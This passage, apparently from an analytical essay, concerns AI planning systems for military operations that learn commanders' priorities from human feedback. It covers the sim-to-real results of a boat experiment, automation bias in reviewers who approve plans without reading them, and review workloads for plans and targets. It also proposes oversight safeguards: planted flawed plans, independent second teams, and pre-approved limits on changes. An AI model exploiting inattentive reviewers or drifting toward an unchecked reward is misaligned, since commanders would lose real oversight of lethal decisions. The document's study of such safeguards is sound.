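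Madison and colleagues observe that most interactive methods learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. They suggest weighting people by their expertise or the quality of their input. They also want the system to pass on critical information from a minority, which can conflict with this weighting. For example, three officers who don't know about a minefield would outvote the one intelligence officer who does.

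In an army, the commander's authority to decide partly settles whose preferences a program should follow. The program can keep a separate reward function for each commander and use the one for whoever is in charge. Staff disagreements then become information for the commander, who may want to see the safe and risky plans side by side.

This arrangement works less well when people change jobs. A new commander inherits a program that has spent months learning someone else's priorities, and must either retrain it or accept those priorities. Madison and colleagues hope that such systems will preserve expertise when staff rotate. That is useful for knowledge about bridges and roads, but a new commander may not share a predecessor's willingness to accept losses. Developers would have to store this knowledge separately from the commander's priorities, which a single reward function doesn't do by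 itself.

### From a wargame to a real operation

The boat experiment is a rare direct test outside the simulator. Crowley and colleagues put the policy that had won 99 of 100 simulated games onto real boats on the Charles River in Boston. It won one game, lost one and drew one against the same kind of computer-controlled opponent. If its win rate had still been 99%, it would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning at most one of the three games.

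The current repeatedly pushed an attacking boat out of bounds, forcing it to return to base. The boats still followed the strategy they had learned, with one defending while the other attacked. The high-level choices therefore carried over better than the results, probably because the lower layer couldn't carry them out as precisely in wind and moving water.

COA-GPT's opponents were easier to plan against than a real enemy. Most of them moved to fixed defensive positions, and their aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. Learning to split the force between two known artillery positions teaches a commander little about an enemy who moves the artillery overnight. Goecks and Waytowich plan to use opponents with their own intentions and strategies.

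A planner can apply a reward learned from wargames to new terrain and a new enemy, but this assumes that people have the same priorities in a game as in war. A player who accepts the loss of six simulated vehicles to save ten hours might not do so if the vehicles were real and had crews inside. Feedback on real plans doesn't have this problem, so one sensible approach is to learn rough weights from wargames and then correct them with the few real decisions available.

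### Approving without checking

A reviewer who is tired, busy or impressed by a program's record may approve its plans without reading them properly. Psychologists call this automation bias. It makes the review useless as a safeguard, and it can also give inaccurate labels to a program that learns from approvals.

Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability that a plan fits the commander's priorities. It assumes that a reviewer approves 98% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, so an approval raises that probability to 91%. If the reviewer is actually approving 90% of bad plans, an approval should raise it only to 52%. A program that doesn't detect this will assign a higher and higher probability to a reward that nobody has really checked.

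None of the experiments described here measured this. The comments in the COA-GPT test were fixed in advance, so nobody had the chance to accept a bad plan. Madison and colleagues call for research on calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves in each kind of situation.

Michini and How wanted the schedules to resemble the operator's own in normal conditions, so that the operator would trust them in an emergency. But the demonstrations contain fewer emergencies than normal days, so the learned reward is least reliable in emergencies, when that trust matters most.

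As a precaution, reviewers can rank the plans before they see which one the program prefers. They can also write one sentence about the main risk in each plan, which is hard to do without reading the plan. The staff can occasionally insert a plan with a known flaw. One such test a day takes 10 minutes, and after 20 days the staff would have a rough estimate of how many flaws their reviewers catch.

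As another safeguard, the Army's paper on division planning recommends handing each plan to a different team before execution. The new team tends to notice problems that the original planners have stopped seeing, and the briefing can take as little as 15 minutes. This could also help with machine-made plans, as long as the second team doesn't get its opinion from the program that made the plan.

### When the pace makes decisions numerous again

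Large-scale combat can put a headquarters back in a position closer to that of a person labelling a fast controller. According to the U.S. Army paper, a division has to plan for three periods at once: the current fight, the next one, and the one after that. The planners for the most distant period plan day by day. As the fight approaches, another team breaks the plan into blocks of two or four hours.

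As an illustration, if a division directs ten subordinate units in two-hour blocks, its plan has 120 entries a day. Reviewing each one for 10 minutes would take 20 hours, or 10 hours with four-hour blocks. The Army authorises five people for the team that does this detailed work, so with two-hour blocks each would spend four hours a day reviewing, on top of planning. The commander can't share out the final approval in the same way.

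Deadlines further limit the time for reviews. Under an Army rule of thumb, a headquarters uses a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to its subordinates. If an attack is 24 hours away, the division has eight hours to plan, and the 20 reviews from the first example would take more than 40% of that time.

Planned strikes leave more time for human review than urgent ones. The Army's planners aim to give targeting staff enough detail to request support 72 to 96 hours ahead, so a person can examine each request properly. Targets that appear during the fight don't allow this. If a program proposed 100 targets a day, a 10-minute review of each would take nearly 17 hours. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take 33 minutes, but 20 seconds may not be enough to check who else is in the building with the target.

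Faster planning software can make the problem worse by leaving human review as the slowest step. Madison and colleagues expect commanders to face shrinking timescales and want machines that adjust a plan as conditions change. If a system like COA-GPT, whose language model drafts a plan in seconds, issued a new plan every five minutes to reduce its losses, an hour of battle would produce 12 plans. Reviewing them at 10 minutes each would take two hours, a labelling load of 2.

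Commanders can do fewer reviews by approving a whole plan together with its permitted changes. For example, they might let units switch to the southern bridge if the northern one is blocked, but require a new approval before anyone fires near a town. The machine can then make frequent, reversible changes on its own, while the commander still makes the decisions that are hard to undo. Someone has to write those limits before the battle and check afterwards that the machine kept to them.
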